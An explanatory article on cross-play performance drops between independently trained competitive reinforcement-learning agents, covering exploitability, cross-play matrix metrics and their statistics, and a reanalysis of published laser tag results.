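# Cross-play performance drops between independently trained competitive agents

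## Playing agents from separate training runs against each other

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in separate runs of the same program with different random seeds. On one small laser tag map, two agents from different runs earned 34.2% less together than agents that had trained together. Researchers call play between agents from different training runs cross-play, and this kind of shortfall a cross-play drop. The code, rewards and map stayed the same and only the partner changed, so part of what the agents earned depended on whom they were playing with. How much of an agent's measured skill is fitted to its training partner varies a good deal from game to game.

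### Policies, seeds and runs

An agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, now usually a neural network. A policy can be random, so that in a given position the agent might step left 70% of the time and fire 30% of the time. The reward is a number that the game returns during play, such as one point each time an agent tags its opponent in laser tag. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Actions that led to high reward become more likely, without anyone showing the agent the correct moves.

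A training run is one complete execution of the training program. Chance affects many parts of it, including the network's starting weights, the moves the agent tries early on and the players' starting positions. The computer chooses all of these using a random number generator, which starts from a number called the random seed. Lanctot and colleagues changed only the seed between their runs.

Separate training runs can produce different styles of play. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained simulated wrestlers, some of which learned to hold a stable stance and knock opponents over with their heads. In a different run, one wrestler learned to charge and the other learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring. Sidestepping makes sense against a charger, but we can't tell from the second run alone how well it would work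 against a head-butter.

### Where the opponents come from

An agent needs an opponent to learn a competitive game. The simplest arrangement is to start two agents from scratch and let each learn by ordinary reinforcement learning, treating the other as part of the environment. Such agents are called independent learners. Because both are learning, each agent's environment keeps changing. Many algorithms are guaranteed to converge in an environment with fixed rules, but Lanctot and colleagues point out that this guarantee no longer holds when the environment includes another learner.

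In the broad sense, self-play is any training in which an agent's opponents come from its own run, including training a pair of independent learners against each other. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) uses a narrower definition, in which the agent plays copies of itself, so every update changes both players at once. This suits games where both sides have the same job, such as chess or sumo, but not a penalty shootout, for which Bansal and colleagues trained one policy to kick and another to defend.

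A program can also save old versions of the policy, called checkpoints, and choose opponents from among them. Bansal and colleagues did this after finding that training against the newest opponent let one agent pull ahead early and left the other unable to recover. Fictitious self-play is more systematic and trains the agent against a uniform mixture of all past policies. This guards against forgetting how to beat old opponents, but many of the games are against weak ones. Prioritized fictitious self-play avoids some of these games by choosing past opponents according to how the agent performs against them. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes overfitting to a single opponent as a well-known fault of plain self-play and presents both forms of fictitious self-play as remedies.

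Old copies of an agent widen the range of opponents, but they come from the same seed and share many of the same behaviors. None of these arrangements includes an opponent from a separate training run.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same number, as when two people divide a cake and a bigger slice for one leaves less for the other. If that number is zero, the game is zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the payoffs can rise or fall together. For example, two drivers who meet at a narrow bridge can both get across quickly or both get stuck.

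Laser tag is general-sum under these rules because the tagger gains a point and the tagged player loses none. A pair's combined score can therefore be high or low. The 34.2% drop in combined score would be impossible in a constant-sum game, where that total is fixed.

A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent. If a goalkeeper always dives left, the best response is to shoot right, but only while the goalkeeper keeps diving left. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone driving on the right. Two drivers who learned in different countries can therefore each follow a sensible rule and still collide.

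Rock-paper-scissors has a single equilibrium, in which both players choose each move a third of the time. Suppose a win scores one point, a loss scores minus one, and a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins half the games, loses a quarter and gains a quarter of a point per game on average. That quarter point is the player's exploitability, which is how much more it loses per game against a best response than it would by playing the equilibrium.

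If this rock-heavy player plays an identical copy of itself, the two will break even however long they play, although either could gain a quarter of a point per game by switching to paper. Lanctot and colleagues sum these possible gains over all players in a measure called NashConv, which they interpret as distance from equilibrium. For this pair, NashConv is half a point, which can't be inferred from their scores against each other.

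### Scores against a training partner

The same thing happens during training, except that both players are changing. The win rate stays near 50% whether both improve at the same rate, neither improves, or both get worse at the same rate. A rising win rate is not much better evidence of improvement, because the partner may be getting worse.

Researchers who breed competing programs by artificial evolution ran into this problem well before deep reinforcement learning. Cartlidge and Bullock (2004), in *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots*, explain it with two populations that play rock-paper-scissors. One population leans towards paper, so the other gains by playing more scissors. The first then does better with rock, and the second moves to paper. Each change is a real improvement against the current opponent, but after a full cycle neither population plays better than before. Cartlidge and Bullock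 conclude that relative scores cannot separate progress from cycling or random drift, and they call plots of such scores over time effectively meaningless.

That may be a little strong, since two players who start out helpless usually do learn something from each other, but recent cases support the warning. *PillagerBench* (2025) describes TactiCrafter, an agent built on language models that plays team contests in the video game Minecraft. It played 20 episodes in a row against an identical copy of itself, and every five episodes the experimenters tested it on a set of built-in opponents. In one contest, its average points difference against them improved from −8 to −1.8 after 15 episodes. In the other, it fell from 3 to −5.2 after 20. The paper's proposed explanation is that an opponent has little effect on a team's own objectives in the first contest, so efficiency carried over, whereas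 in the second the agent overfitted to its own strategies. The numbers are rough, since there were only three repetitions and one test episode per opponent at each checkpoint.

Singh (2026) reports in *Territory Paint Wars* that the win rate between two learners in a tile-painting game stayed near 50% while one of them went from usually beating an opponent that moved at random to usually losing to it.

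### Two readings of a drop

An agent that does well with its partner but badly with an agent from another run may simply be weak. If so, the weakness went unnoticed because its partner was no better or had matching gaps. Alternatively, the agent may be competent but rely on habits it shared with its partner, like a driver who learned to keep left and now drives where everyone keeps right. Such habits arise through co-adaptation, in which each agent's behaviour comes to depend on the other's particular habits.

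The literature does not always keep these apart. Bansal and colleagues observed that after very long training their policies were good against particular types of opponent but did not carry over to others, such as opponents from a different seed. That observation fits either reading. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) is more specific: the worry there is about conventions peculiar to one seed, which work with a partner from the same run and fail with a new one. (Its simulated drivers in fact did about as well across seeds as within them.)

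The two explanations predict different results. An agent that is weak in general should struggle against nearly everyone, including simple scripted opponents and perhaps even random ones. An agent that depends on shared habits should cope with simple opponents and do well against an agent from another run that settled on the same habits. The second explanation also predicts a small drop in games where the players barely affect one another, because conventions matter little there.

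In a purely competitive game, it is harder to distinguish a shared habit from a weakness. If two laser tag players train together and neither ever attacks from behind, neither learns to look behind itself. This habit is a weakness only against opponents who do attack from behind. Whether to call such an agent competent depends on how common those opponents are, which can't be determined from the results of its own training run.

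### Tests against strangers, past selves and trained adversaries

Cross-play is easy to confuse with two other tests, and a good result on one of the three is often weak evidence about the others. Simione and Nolfi (2019), who work on competitive evolution, have terms for part of the difference. Local progress is improvement against current competitors, historical progress against past ones, and global progress against new ones. They stress that prolonged success against one's competitors need not bring global progress, a point they credit to earlier work by Miconi.

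Playing an agent against its own past versions measures its progress over training. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), the final policy from each of three runs played checkpoints from throughout training, with 1,000 games per pairing. Wins and draws together stayed above 50% against every checkpoint. This is a low bar, because two identical players would also clear it if some of their games were drawn. The result was stronger in a boxing game, where the final policy won over 80% of its games against every earlier checkpoint. That is good evidence against forgetting, but the opponents were all earlier versions of the same agent. Four people also played five games each in a sumo contest and won two of the twenty.

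In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon argue that testing an individual only on the population it evolved against is like confusing a training set with a test set. A machine learning system learns from the training set, while the test set is held back to check whether it learned anything general. Opponents from other runs are the nearest equivalent of held-back data, which is why cross-play is useful.

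The remaining test is to freeze an agent and train a new opponent to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues ran this test on simulated robots that Bansal's team had released. In a game where a runner must get past a blocker, their adversarial blocker never stood up, yet it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. It trained on less than 3% as much experience as its victim. Very strong agents also fail this test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports a successful attack on the Go program KataGo at search settings well beyond human strength. Such attacks give only a lower bound on an agent's exploitability, because the attacker may not have found the best response.

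Cross-play only tests an agent against opponents that have never played it and were not trained to exploit its flaws, whereas an adversary is trained to find the agent's worst case, however rare. An agent can therefore do well in cross-play and still lose badly to an adversary. Gleave and colleagues say this of their own victim agents, which by their account beat a range of opponents and so did not depend on their training partners in the way Lanctot and colleagues describe.

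The rock-heavy player's average score varies with its opponent. It breaks even against a copy of itself. It gains a sixteenth of a point per game against an earlier version of itself that chose scissors half the time and the other moves a quarter each, which looks like progress. But it loses a sixteenth of a point per game against a player from another run that favours paper to the same degree, and a quarter of a point against an opponent trained to beat it, which plays only paper.

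## How to read a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix has one row and one column for each training run. To make one for a two-player game, Lanctot and colleagues run the same training program D times, changing only the random seed. Each run produces one policy for each player. They then pair every player 1 policy with every player 2 policy, including the one it trained with, and run each pair for 100 episodes (complete plays of the game). Player 1's run determines the row and player 2's run determines the column. Each cell holds the sum of the two players' scores, averaged over the 100 episodes.

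The D cells on the diagonal are for policies that trained together, and the other D² − D cells are for strangers. Five runs make 5 cells on the diagonal and 20 off it. If D̄ is the mean of the diagonal and Ō the mean of the other cells, the average proportional loss is

R₋ = (D̄ − Ō) / D̄

The 34.2% drop in laser tag comes from a D̄ of 30.44 and an Ō of 20.03. An R₋ of 0 means that strangers do as well on average as training partners, and an R₋ of 1 means that their average reward is zero. When D̄ is positive, a negative R₋ means that strangers do better than partners.

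The same table is standard in research on zero-shot coordination, which tries to train agents to cooperate with partners they have never met. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, summarise it by the plain difference D̄ − Ō. They define the score between two runs as the average over both role assignments, which leaves Ō unchanged.

### Weak runs can also cause a drop

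If each player adds a fixed amount to the score, whoever the other player is, D̄ and Ō are equal and R₋ is 0, even if some runs are much better than others. This is because every policy appears once on the diagonal and D − 1 times off it, so all policies have equal weight in both averages. R₋ therefore reflects only the part of the score that depends on the combination of players.

That part need not come from shared habits. Suppose a game gives a pair 10 points if both players are competent and 4 if either is weak, and three of eight runs produce weak players. Weak players are in 3 of the 8 diagonal cells but 36 of the 56 others. D̄ is 7.75, Ō is about 6.1 and R₋ is about 0.21, although no agent has adapted to anyone. Wolski and colleagues had a similar problem with one of their programs, for which three of the eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest. They warn that such seeds take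 part in a disproportionate number of pairings.

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, write that a drop after swapping partners shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where the players used it. They define a convention as a self-sustaining regularity that settles a choice between alternatives, such as which side of the road to drive on. They are right about these limits, but a drop doesn't show that a convention existed unless the runs are about equally good. Readers can check this on the diagonal.

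### Several players and separate roles

For games with n players, Lanctot and colleagues give each player i a separate payoff tensor, U_i, which is a table with one dimension per player. With d runs, each tensor has dⁿ entries, so four players and five runs give 625. In their example, U₄[0][3][2][2] is player 4's average payoff when player 1 comes from run 0, player 2 from run 3, and players 3 and 4 both from run 2.

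D̄_i is the mean of the d entries in which all players come from the same run, and Ō_i is the mean of the other dⁿ − d. Each player has a separate R₋. Lanctot and colleagues suggest listing all of them, because in an asymmetric game one role may lose much more than another. When n is large, they estimate Ō_i from a sample of entries, and the number sampled grows only in proportion to d.

This Ō_i averages over both groups of strangers and groups in which some players trained together, like players 3 and 4 in the example. Of the 620 entries off the diagonal, only 120 have four players from four different runs. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cross-play average in cooperative games as one over only that kind of entry. That average better measures how an agent does among strangers,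 since two teammates who trained together may be enough to keep a group working.

### What averages miss in constant-sum games

In a constant-sum game, each player's payoffs need a separate table, because every cell of the summed table contains the same number, c, whatever the agents have learned.

With separate tables, D̄₁ + D̄₂ = c, because the two payoffs add up to c in every diagonal cell. For the same reason, Ō₁ + Ō₂ = c. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

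D̄₁ − Ō₁ = −(D̄₂ − Ō₂)

One role's average drop equals the other role's average gain, so the two roles cannot both do worse on average against opponents from other training runs, however badly both have overfitted.

In this invented example, three runs, A, B and C, each train a keeper and a kicker for penalty kicks. Each cell gives the percentage of shots that the keeper saves.

| | Kicker A | Kicker B | Kicker C |
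|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper A | 60 | 25 | 35 |
| Keeper B | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| Keeper C | 40 | 30 | 60 |

Keepers save 60% of shots from their own kicker and an average of 30% from the other kickers, so their R₋ is (60 − 30)/60 = 0.5. Kickers score 40% of the time against their own keeper and 70% against the others, so the kickers' R₋ is (40 − 70)/40 = −0.75. Both rates change by 30 percentage points, and the R₋ values differ in size only because that change is divided by 60 for keepers and 40 for kickers.

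Kicker A scores 40% of the time against the keeper it trained with, 70% against keeper B and 60% against keeper C. The kickers may score more against new keepers only because those keepers have not learned their particular habits. The kickers could be just as predictable as before, so the higher rates are not enough to conclude that the keepers overfitted and the kickers learned something general.

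R₋ also depends on how the game is scored. Suppose we score the same shots so that a save is worth 1 point to the keeper and −1 to the kicker, and a goal the reverse. The keepers' average falls from 0.2 to −0.4, so their R₋ is 3. The kickers' average rises from −0.2 to 0.4, but their R₋ is also 3 because the denominator is now negative. Their gain therefore looks like a loss of 300%. Lanctot and colleagues introduce R₋ for games with non-negative rewards, where this can't happen, but their appendix extends it to arbitrary rewards, for which the plain difference is safer.

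The averages are even less useful if each run trains a single policy to play both sides of a symmetric zero-sum game. Let u(i, j) be the average payoff of run i's policy against run j's. One side's gain is the other's loss, so u(i, j) = −u(j, i). Every diagonal cell is therefore 0, and each off-diagonal cell cancels its mirror image. This makes D̄ and Ō both 0 and leaves R₋ undefined. If the cells hold win rates instead, with a draw counted as half a win, both means are 50% and R₋ is always 0.

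Some papers assign a value when the ratio is undefined. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) divides two agents' cross-play score by their scores with their own partners, and sets the ratio to 1 if both are 0, because both agents have then failed at the task. This is reasonable in the paper's cooperative cooking game, but in a symmetric zero-sum game two experts would also score 0.

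A run that beats all the others has a high row average, but row averages can miss patterns that the individual cells show. If one run learns to play only rock, another only paper and a third only scissors, each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so every row averages 0 even though every game between different runs has a winner.

### What a change proves about equilibrium

In two-player zero-sum games, we have a stronger reason to look at the cells because equilibrium strategies are interchangeable, as *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) and *Student of Games* (2021) both state. If two runs each find an equilibrium, we can swap their players and still have an equilibrium with the same payoffs.

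To prove this, let u(x, y) be player 1's average payoff when player 1 uses strategy x and player 2 uses y, so player 2 gets −u(x, y). Suppose (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) are both equilibria.

- In the first equilibrium, player 2 can't gain by switching to y₂, so u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂).
- In the second, player 1 can't gain by switching to x₁, so u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂).

Together these give u(x₁, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₂). Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 gives u(x₂, y₂) ≤ u(x₂, y₁) ≤ u(x₁, y₁), so all four payoffs are equal. The swapped pair (x₁, y₂) is also an equilibrium, because player 1 cannot get more than u(x₂, y₂) against y₂, and player 2 cannot hold player 1 below u(x₁, y₁) against x₁.

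The common payoff is the value of the game, v. If every run found an equilibrium, every cell of player 1's table would be v, apart from sampling noise, even if the runs found different equilibria. So if a role's average payoff differs between opponents from the same run and opponents from other runs by more than sampling noise, at least one run was not at equilibrium. The same holds in any two-player constant-sum game, since subtracting a constant from the payoffs doesn't change either player's best responses.

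The difference between cells also gives a lower bound on the largest exploitability in the table. If every strategy had an exploitability below e, every cell would lie within e of v, so any two cells would differ by less than 2e. The penalty table has cells of 60 and 20, which differ by 40, so at least one of its keepers or kickers must be exploitable by 20 percentage points or more.

The same method gives a bound for a single run. Some keeper saves 60% of kicker A's shots, and some kicker holds keeper A to 25%. The gains that keeper A and kicker A could each make by switching alone to a best reply therefore total at least 35 percentage points, which is a lower bound on their NashConv. The split of those 35 points between keeper and kicker depends on v, the equilibrium save rate, which isn't in the table. If v is 40%, keeper A is exploitable by at least 15 points and kicker A by at least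 20. If v is 55%, the lower bounds are 30 and 5.

These results hold only if payoffs are constant-sum, and a small change to the reward can break this condition. For example, Lanctot and colleagues penalised agents for illegal moves in Leduc poker, a six-card version of poker. The penalty made the game general-sum, so they calculated exploitability on the original game.

### A flat matrix proves much less

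Suppose three runs all learn to play only rock. Every game between their policies is a draw, so the matrix has the same value on and off the diagonal. But paper always beats all three policies. If a win is worth one point, each policy's exploitability is one point per game, the highest possible.

The lower bound from the last section is 0 here, because none of the three runs contains a player that uses paper. If a training program leads every seed into the same mistake, more runs won't expose it. A flat matrix is better evidence of low exploitability when the runs play in visibly different styles, but even then it doesn't give an upper bound.

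### Collapse at equilibrium in general-sum games

In general-sum games, a drop no longer proves that any run missed an equilibrium. In the example of drivers who keep to different sides of the road, suppose each driver gets one point if they pass and nothing if they collide. Both drivers learn to keep left in two of four training runs and right in the other two. Each pair is at equilibrium, so every run's exploitability, measured by NashConv, is 0. All four diagonal cells show two points. Off the diagonal, only 4 of the 12 pairings pass, so Ō is two thirds of a point and R₋ is two thirds.

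Forkel and colleagues give an example in which a safer choice was available. Two players each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| Action 2 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A pair that trains to maximise its own score will settle on action 1 or action 2 and earn 2. If the two conventions are equally common, players from separately trained pairs earn 2 half the time and −2 the other half, which gives an average of 0 and an R₋ of 1. Players who always choose action 3 earn 1 with any partner, so their diagonal score is lower (1 instead of 2) but their off-diagonal average is higher (1 instead of 0). Both players choosing action 3 is also an equilibrium.

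R₋ can exceed 1 in such games. In another of their examples, one player sees a cat or a dog and signals "on" or "off", and the other guesses the animal. Partners who share a code earn 10. If their codes are opposite, the guess is always wrong and they lose 10, so R₋ for two such runs is 2.

Laser tag is one of these games, so its drop in combined score does not by itself show that any pair was not at equilibrium. To test that, one would have to hold one player fixed and check whether training the other improves its score.

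### Uncertainty comes mainly from the runs

Every cell of a cross-play matrix has some noise from the limited number of games, but playing more games reduces it and takes little time. Forkel and colleagues could play 5,000 games of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in about a quarter of a second, while training one of their two-player agents took more than 40 hours. It is harder to find out how much the result would change with a new set of training runs, because each run takes so long.

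Resampling games from one trained model doesn't show how much results vary between training seeds. Fukushima and Puphal measured how much more often agents' card plays in Hanabi succeeded than the literal content of the hints would predict. Resampling one model's games gave a 95% interval from 21.34 to 22.02 percentage points. Across five models trained from different seeds, the standard deviation was 1.53 points, more than twice the width of that interval.

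Nor can we treat the cells as separate observations, since a run with an unusual policy affects its whole row and column. The same problem arises in face recognition, where researchers compare photographs of the same person (the diagonal) and of different people (the other cells). Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, give the variance of the off-diagonal mean. In the notation used here, if s₁₂ is the score between runs 1 and 2, averaged over both role assignments, it is

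Var(Ō) = [2 Var(s₁₂) + 4(D − 2) Cov(s₁₂, s₁₃)] / [D(D − 1)]

Var(s₁₂) measures how much the score varies between random pairs of runs. Cov(s₁₂, s₁₃) is the covariance between the scores of two pairings that share a run. With five runs, the covariance gets six times the weight of the variance, and leaving it out can make a result look much more certain than it is.

In the driving example, suppose that 80% of all possible runs learn to keep left, so that two random runs agree 68% of the time. If we repeated a five-run experiment many times, the share of off-diagonal pairings that pass would have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points. Treating the 20 off-diagonal cells as independent would give only about 10 percentage points. In roughly a third of these experiments, all five runs would keep left and the matrix would show no drop.

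Forkel and colleagues point out that the usual off-diagonal mean is unbiased, but its usual standard error is wrong for this reason. They propose using each run in only one pairing, so that eight runs give four independent scores in a two-player game. Wolski and colleagues adopt this method, which is simple and correct but discards most of the table. Forkel and colleagues kept the older formula for their main Hanabi results, partly because of the cost of training.

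The alternative is to keep every cell and resample whole runs, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap. Davezies, D'Haultfœuille and Guyonvarch (2019), in *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays*, prove that the following recipe works for pairwise data as the number of units grows. For a cross-play matrix, the units are runs:

1. Draw D runs at random from the original D, with replacement, so that some runs come up more than once and others not at all.
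2. Give each off-diagonal cell a weight equal to the product of the number of times its two runs came up. Weight each diagonal cell by the number of times its run came up.
3. Recalculate D̄, Ō and R₋ with these weights.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If five draws give runs 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5, the cells pairing runs 2 and 3 count twice and run 4 drops out. The two copies of run 2 can also be paired with each other, but that cell is on the diagonal, and including it would bias the cross-play average toward the self-play score. We can leave such pairings out and divide by the remaining weight. Fogliato and colleagues instead fill them with the overall off-diagonal mean.

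When resampling a cross-play matrix, each run's row and column should be drawn together, because row 2 and column 2, for example, come from the same training run. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, resamples rows and columns separately, which suits data such as customers' ratings of films, where one axis is customers and the other is films.

Five runs are still a small sample. Davezies and colleagues show that the error generally shrinks with the square root of the number of units, so going from 5 runs to 20 only about halves it, even though the number of off-diagonal cells rises from 20 to 380. *Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024) tested bootstrap intervals for comparisons between learning algorithms and concluded that they need at least 100 seeds per algorithm and environment to be trustworthy. That figure may not carry over exactly to cross-play,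 which is a different kind of comparison, but few cross-play studies use anywhere near that many runs.

With very few runs, the bootstrap can also fail completely. If all five drivers keep left, every resampled matrix is flat, and the 95% interval for R₋ is 0 to 0.

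## Laser tag: independent learners that score less with strangers

The 34.2% drop comes from the smallest of three laser tag maps. On the largest, agents from different training runs earned 71.7% less together than agents that had trained together. Lanctot and colleagues also tested independent learners in two games without shooting and found almost no drop.

### The game and the agents

Two players move around a grid with walls. Each receives a small colour image of its surroundings, which extends 17 cells ahead, 10 to each side and 2 behind. Including the player's own row and column, this view is 21 cells wide and 20 long.

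A player can step forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, stay still, or fire a beam of unlimited range straight ahead. Two more actions combine a forward step with a turn. Both players choose their actions at the same time, and the program carries them out in random order. Two hits teleport the target to a spawn point, one of the cells where players enter the map, and the shooter gets 1 point. The target loses no points. An episode lasts 1,000 steps.

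A teleported player has to find its opponent again before it can score, so each player would rather shoot first. But if the two rarely meet, neither scores much.

The agents were independent learners with separate neural networks, trained with Reactor, an algorithm that had some of the best results on Atari video games at the time. Reactor keeps a large store of past experience and learns from it repeatedly, correcting for changes in the policy since that experience was collected. The networks also had a memory that carried information between steps, so an agent could in principle remember where it last saw its opponent. It could also learn to adjust to an opponent's style during an episode, but training against a single partner gives it little practice at that.

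### Results on five maps

The table gives the average combined score per episode. The two published matrices, for small2 and small4, each cover five runs, with 100 test episodes per pairing.

| Game and map | Training partners | Strangers | Difference | R₋ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 10.41 | 0.342 |
| Laser tag, small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 14.00 | 0.607 |
| Laser tag, small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 14.44 | 0.717 |
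| Gathering, field | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.45 | 0.003 |
| Pathfinding, merge | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.41 | 0.022 |

Lanctot and colleagues report an R₋ of 0.625 for small3 in both the conference paper and the longer version with appendices, but the two means printed beside it give 0.607. One of the three printed numbers must be wrong, and we can't tell which without the matrix for small3. The error matters little, since either value of R₋ puts small3 between the other two maps.

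### Fewer tags in total

Every point in laser tag is a tag, so the combined score is the total number of tags both players make. On small2, training partners made a tag about every 33 steps, while strangers made one about every 50. On small4, training partners made a tag about every 50 steps and strangers about every 175.

These totals combine both players' tags, so a score of 20 could mean ten tags each or twenty by one player and none by the other. The total might even be high when a strong player meets a helpless one, because the strong player could tag the other repeatedly. The drop therefore means only that two strangers made fewer tags between them, not that agents lost to strangers.

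Lanctot and colleagues write that an independently trained policy could expect to lose 34.2% of its reward when playing with a stranger. That is right for the average player, but some players may have scored more against strangers than against their own partners. Separate tables for the two players would show whether any did, but the published laser tag matrices contain only the sums of both players' rewards.

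Lanctot and colleagues call their grid games coordination games, and their appendix labels videos of training partners as coordination and videos of strangers as miscoordination. But one conference reviewer described the work as an analysis of two-player competitive games and complained that the experiments included no collaborative games, and another summarised the result as a loss of reward against new opponent behaviour.

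Both descriptions fit part of the game. The players compete over who shoots first, but they share an interest in meeting often. A drop in their combined score shows that they achieve less together, but it doesn't show whether either agent became worse at beating its opponent. Laser tag is therefore of limited use for studying competitive skill, although researchers often cite it as evidence that competitive agents overfit to their opponents.

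### Inside the matrices

The individual cells are more informative than the averages. This is the matrix for small2, with training partners on the diagonal from top left to bottom right:

| small2 | Player 2, run 0 | Player 2, run 1 | Player 2, run 2 | Player 2, run 3 | Player 2, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run 0 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 23.9 | 3.7 | 9.2 |
| Player 1, run 1 | 29.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 11.0 | 15.5 |
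| Player 1, run 2 | 14.6 | 12.9 | 30.3 | 7.3 | 23.8 |
| Player 1, run 3 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 27.6 | 30.6 | 26.2 |
| Player 1, run 4 | 25.1 | 27.3 | 29.6 | 5.3 | 29.8 |

The five pairs of training partners have almost identical scores, from 29.8 to 30.8, but pairs of strangers range from 3.7 to 31.7. This variation isn't visible in the training partners' scores alone. Seven of the 20 pairs of strangers made more than 27 tags per episode and eight made fewer than 16, so few pairs had a drop close to the average of 34.2%.

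Run 3 is the oddest. Its player 1 does well with everyone, averaging 28.2 with strangers. Its player 2 averages only 6.8 with strangers, the worst of any player on this map, yet the two score 30.6 together. Player 1 may be making up for a weak partner, so the even diagonal doesn't rule out a weak player. Leaving out this player 2 lowers R₋ from 0.34 to about 0.23, so one policy out of ten accounts for roughly a third of the drop.

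But we can't be sure this player is weak. It may rarely fire or be good at avoiding its opponent, and either would lower the combined score. The separate scores would also help tell which.

On small4 most strangers did badly:

| small4 | Player 2, run 0 | Player 2, run 1 | Player 2, run 2 | Player 2, run 3 | Player 2, run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1, run 0 | 23.0 | 2.9 | 18.5 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
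| Player 1, run 1 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 11.3 | 0.8 | 8.2 |
| Player 1, run 2 | 18.2 | 2.3 | 20.0 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Player 1, run 3 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 4.1 | 20.5 | 4.7 |
| Player 1, run 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 3.9 | 19.2 |

Thirteen of the 20 pairs made fewer than five tags per episode, and four made fewer than one. By contrast, the players from runs 0 and 2 scored 18.5 and 18.2 when they swapped partners. The columns for these two runs are also nearly the same, because their player 2 policies got similar scores to each other whichever player 1 they met. The rows for the two runs are similar as well. These runs probably learned much the same way of playing, as did runs 0 and 1 on small2, whose scores also barely drop when they swap partners.

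We would expect this if agents rely on habits they share with a partner. Differences in general strength can't explain it alone. On small4, player 1 from run 0 scores 7.1 with player 2 from run 3 and 0.6 with player 2 from run 4. The order is reversed for player 1 from run 1, which scores 0.8 and 8.2. If the two player 2 policies differed only in general strength, both player 1 policies should score higher with the same one.

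*Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) measured the similarity between cooperative agents directly. Its 30 models, ten from each of three training methods, played 10,000 games in each of 900 pairings. Agents scored higher the more similar a new partner was to their training partner, and the correlation was strong. It would be easy to measure similarity the same way in laser tag, by showing two agents the same images and counting how often they choose the same action.

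Each map has only five runs, so one unusual run could change the result a lot. Leaving out each run in turn gives an R₋ between 0.29 and 0.39 on small2 and between 0.63 and 0.79 on small4. No single run is therefore responsible for the drop on either map, or for the larger drop on small4. This rough check doesn't measure how much the results would differ with five new runs.

### Two games without tagging

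In gathering, players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back at a fixed rate. In pathfinding, each player has its own destination, and both get 1 point when both have arrived. Lanctot and colleagues found no real drop in either game, "presumably because coordination is not required and the policies are independent".

Pathfinding usually requires little coordination, even though neither player gets anything until both arrive. A player's best plan is to take the shortest route to its own destination, whatever the other does, except where the players can block each other. The map is called merge, which suggests that the two routes meet somewhere, and a rule about who goes first could be useful there. If the agents needed such a rule, most runs must have learned compatible ones, because agents paired with strangers scored only 2.2% less.

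The pathfinding scores are somewhat puzzling. According to the paper, the episode ends when both players arrive, which would limit their combined score to 2 points. The training partners' average of 108.73 makes sense only if players restart many times within the 1,000 steps. Training partners would then complete about 54 rounds, or one every 18 steps, and strangers about 53. The comparison is still fair if all pairs played under the same rules.

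Gathering is a weaker test than it appears. If two agents eat apples about as fast as they grow back, their combined score depends almost entirely on the supply, not on how they play. A greedy agent could take most of a stranger's apples without changing the total. The game would be close to constant-sum, so the combined score couldn't reveal a drop. An R₋ of 0.003 therefore shows that the pair still collected the apples, but not that each agent did as well against a stranger as against its partner.

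In gathering and pathfinding, agents could still find their way around and reach apples or destinations with an unfamiliar player on the map, so a stranger's presence alone doesn't ruin an agent's play. This fits the paper's explanation, but both games differ from laser tag in several ways, including the map and how players earn points. A closer control would keep the shooting and reduce the need to guess what the opponent is doing, for example by always showing each player where the other is.

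### Partial observability and map size

That control would also test the paper's claim that the problem gets worse as the map grows and more of it is out of view. Lanctot and colleagues describe small2 as almost fully observable, meaning that a player can see nearly everything that matters.

An agent that can see its opponent can react to its opponent's moves. Hiding the opponent would plausibly increase the drop because the agent then has to guess where the opponent went, based only on where its training partner used to go, and that guess may be useless against a stranger.

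However, the paper compared three maps of different sizes and kept the window at 21 by 20 cells throughout, so it never changed the view separately from the map. On a larger map, players take longer to find each other and have more routes to choose from. They also get less practice at shooting, because a training episode contains fewer encounters. Any of these differences could make strangers do worse even if both players saw the whole map.

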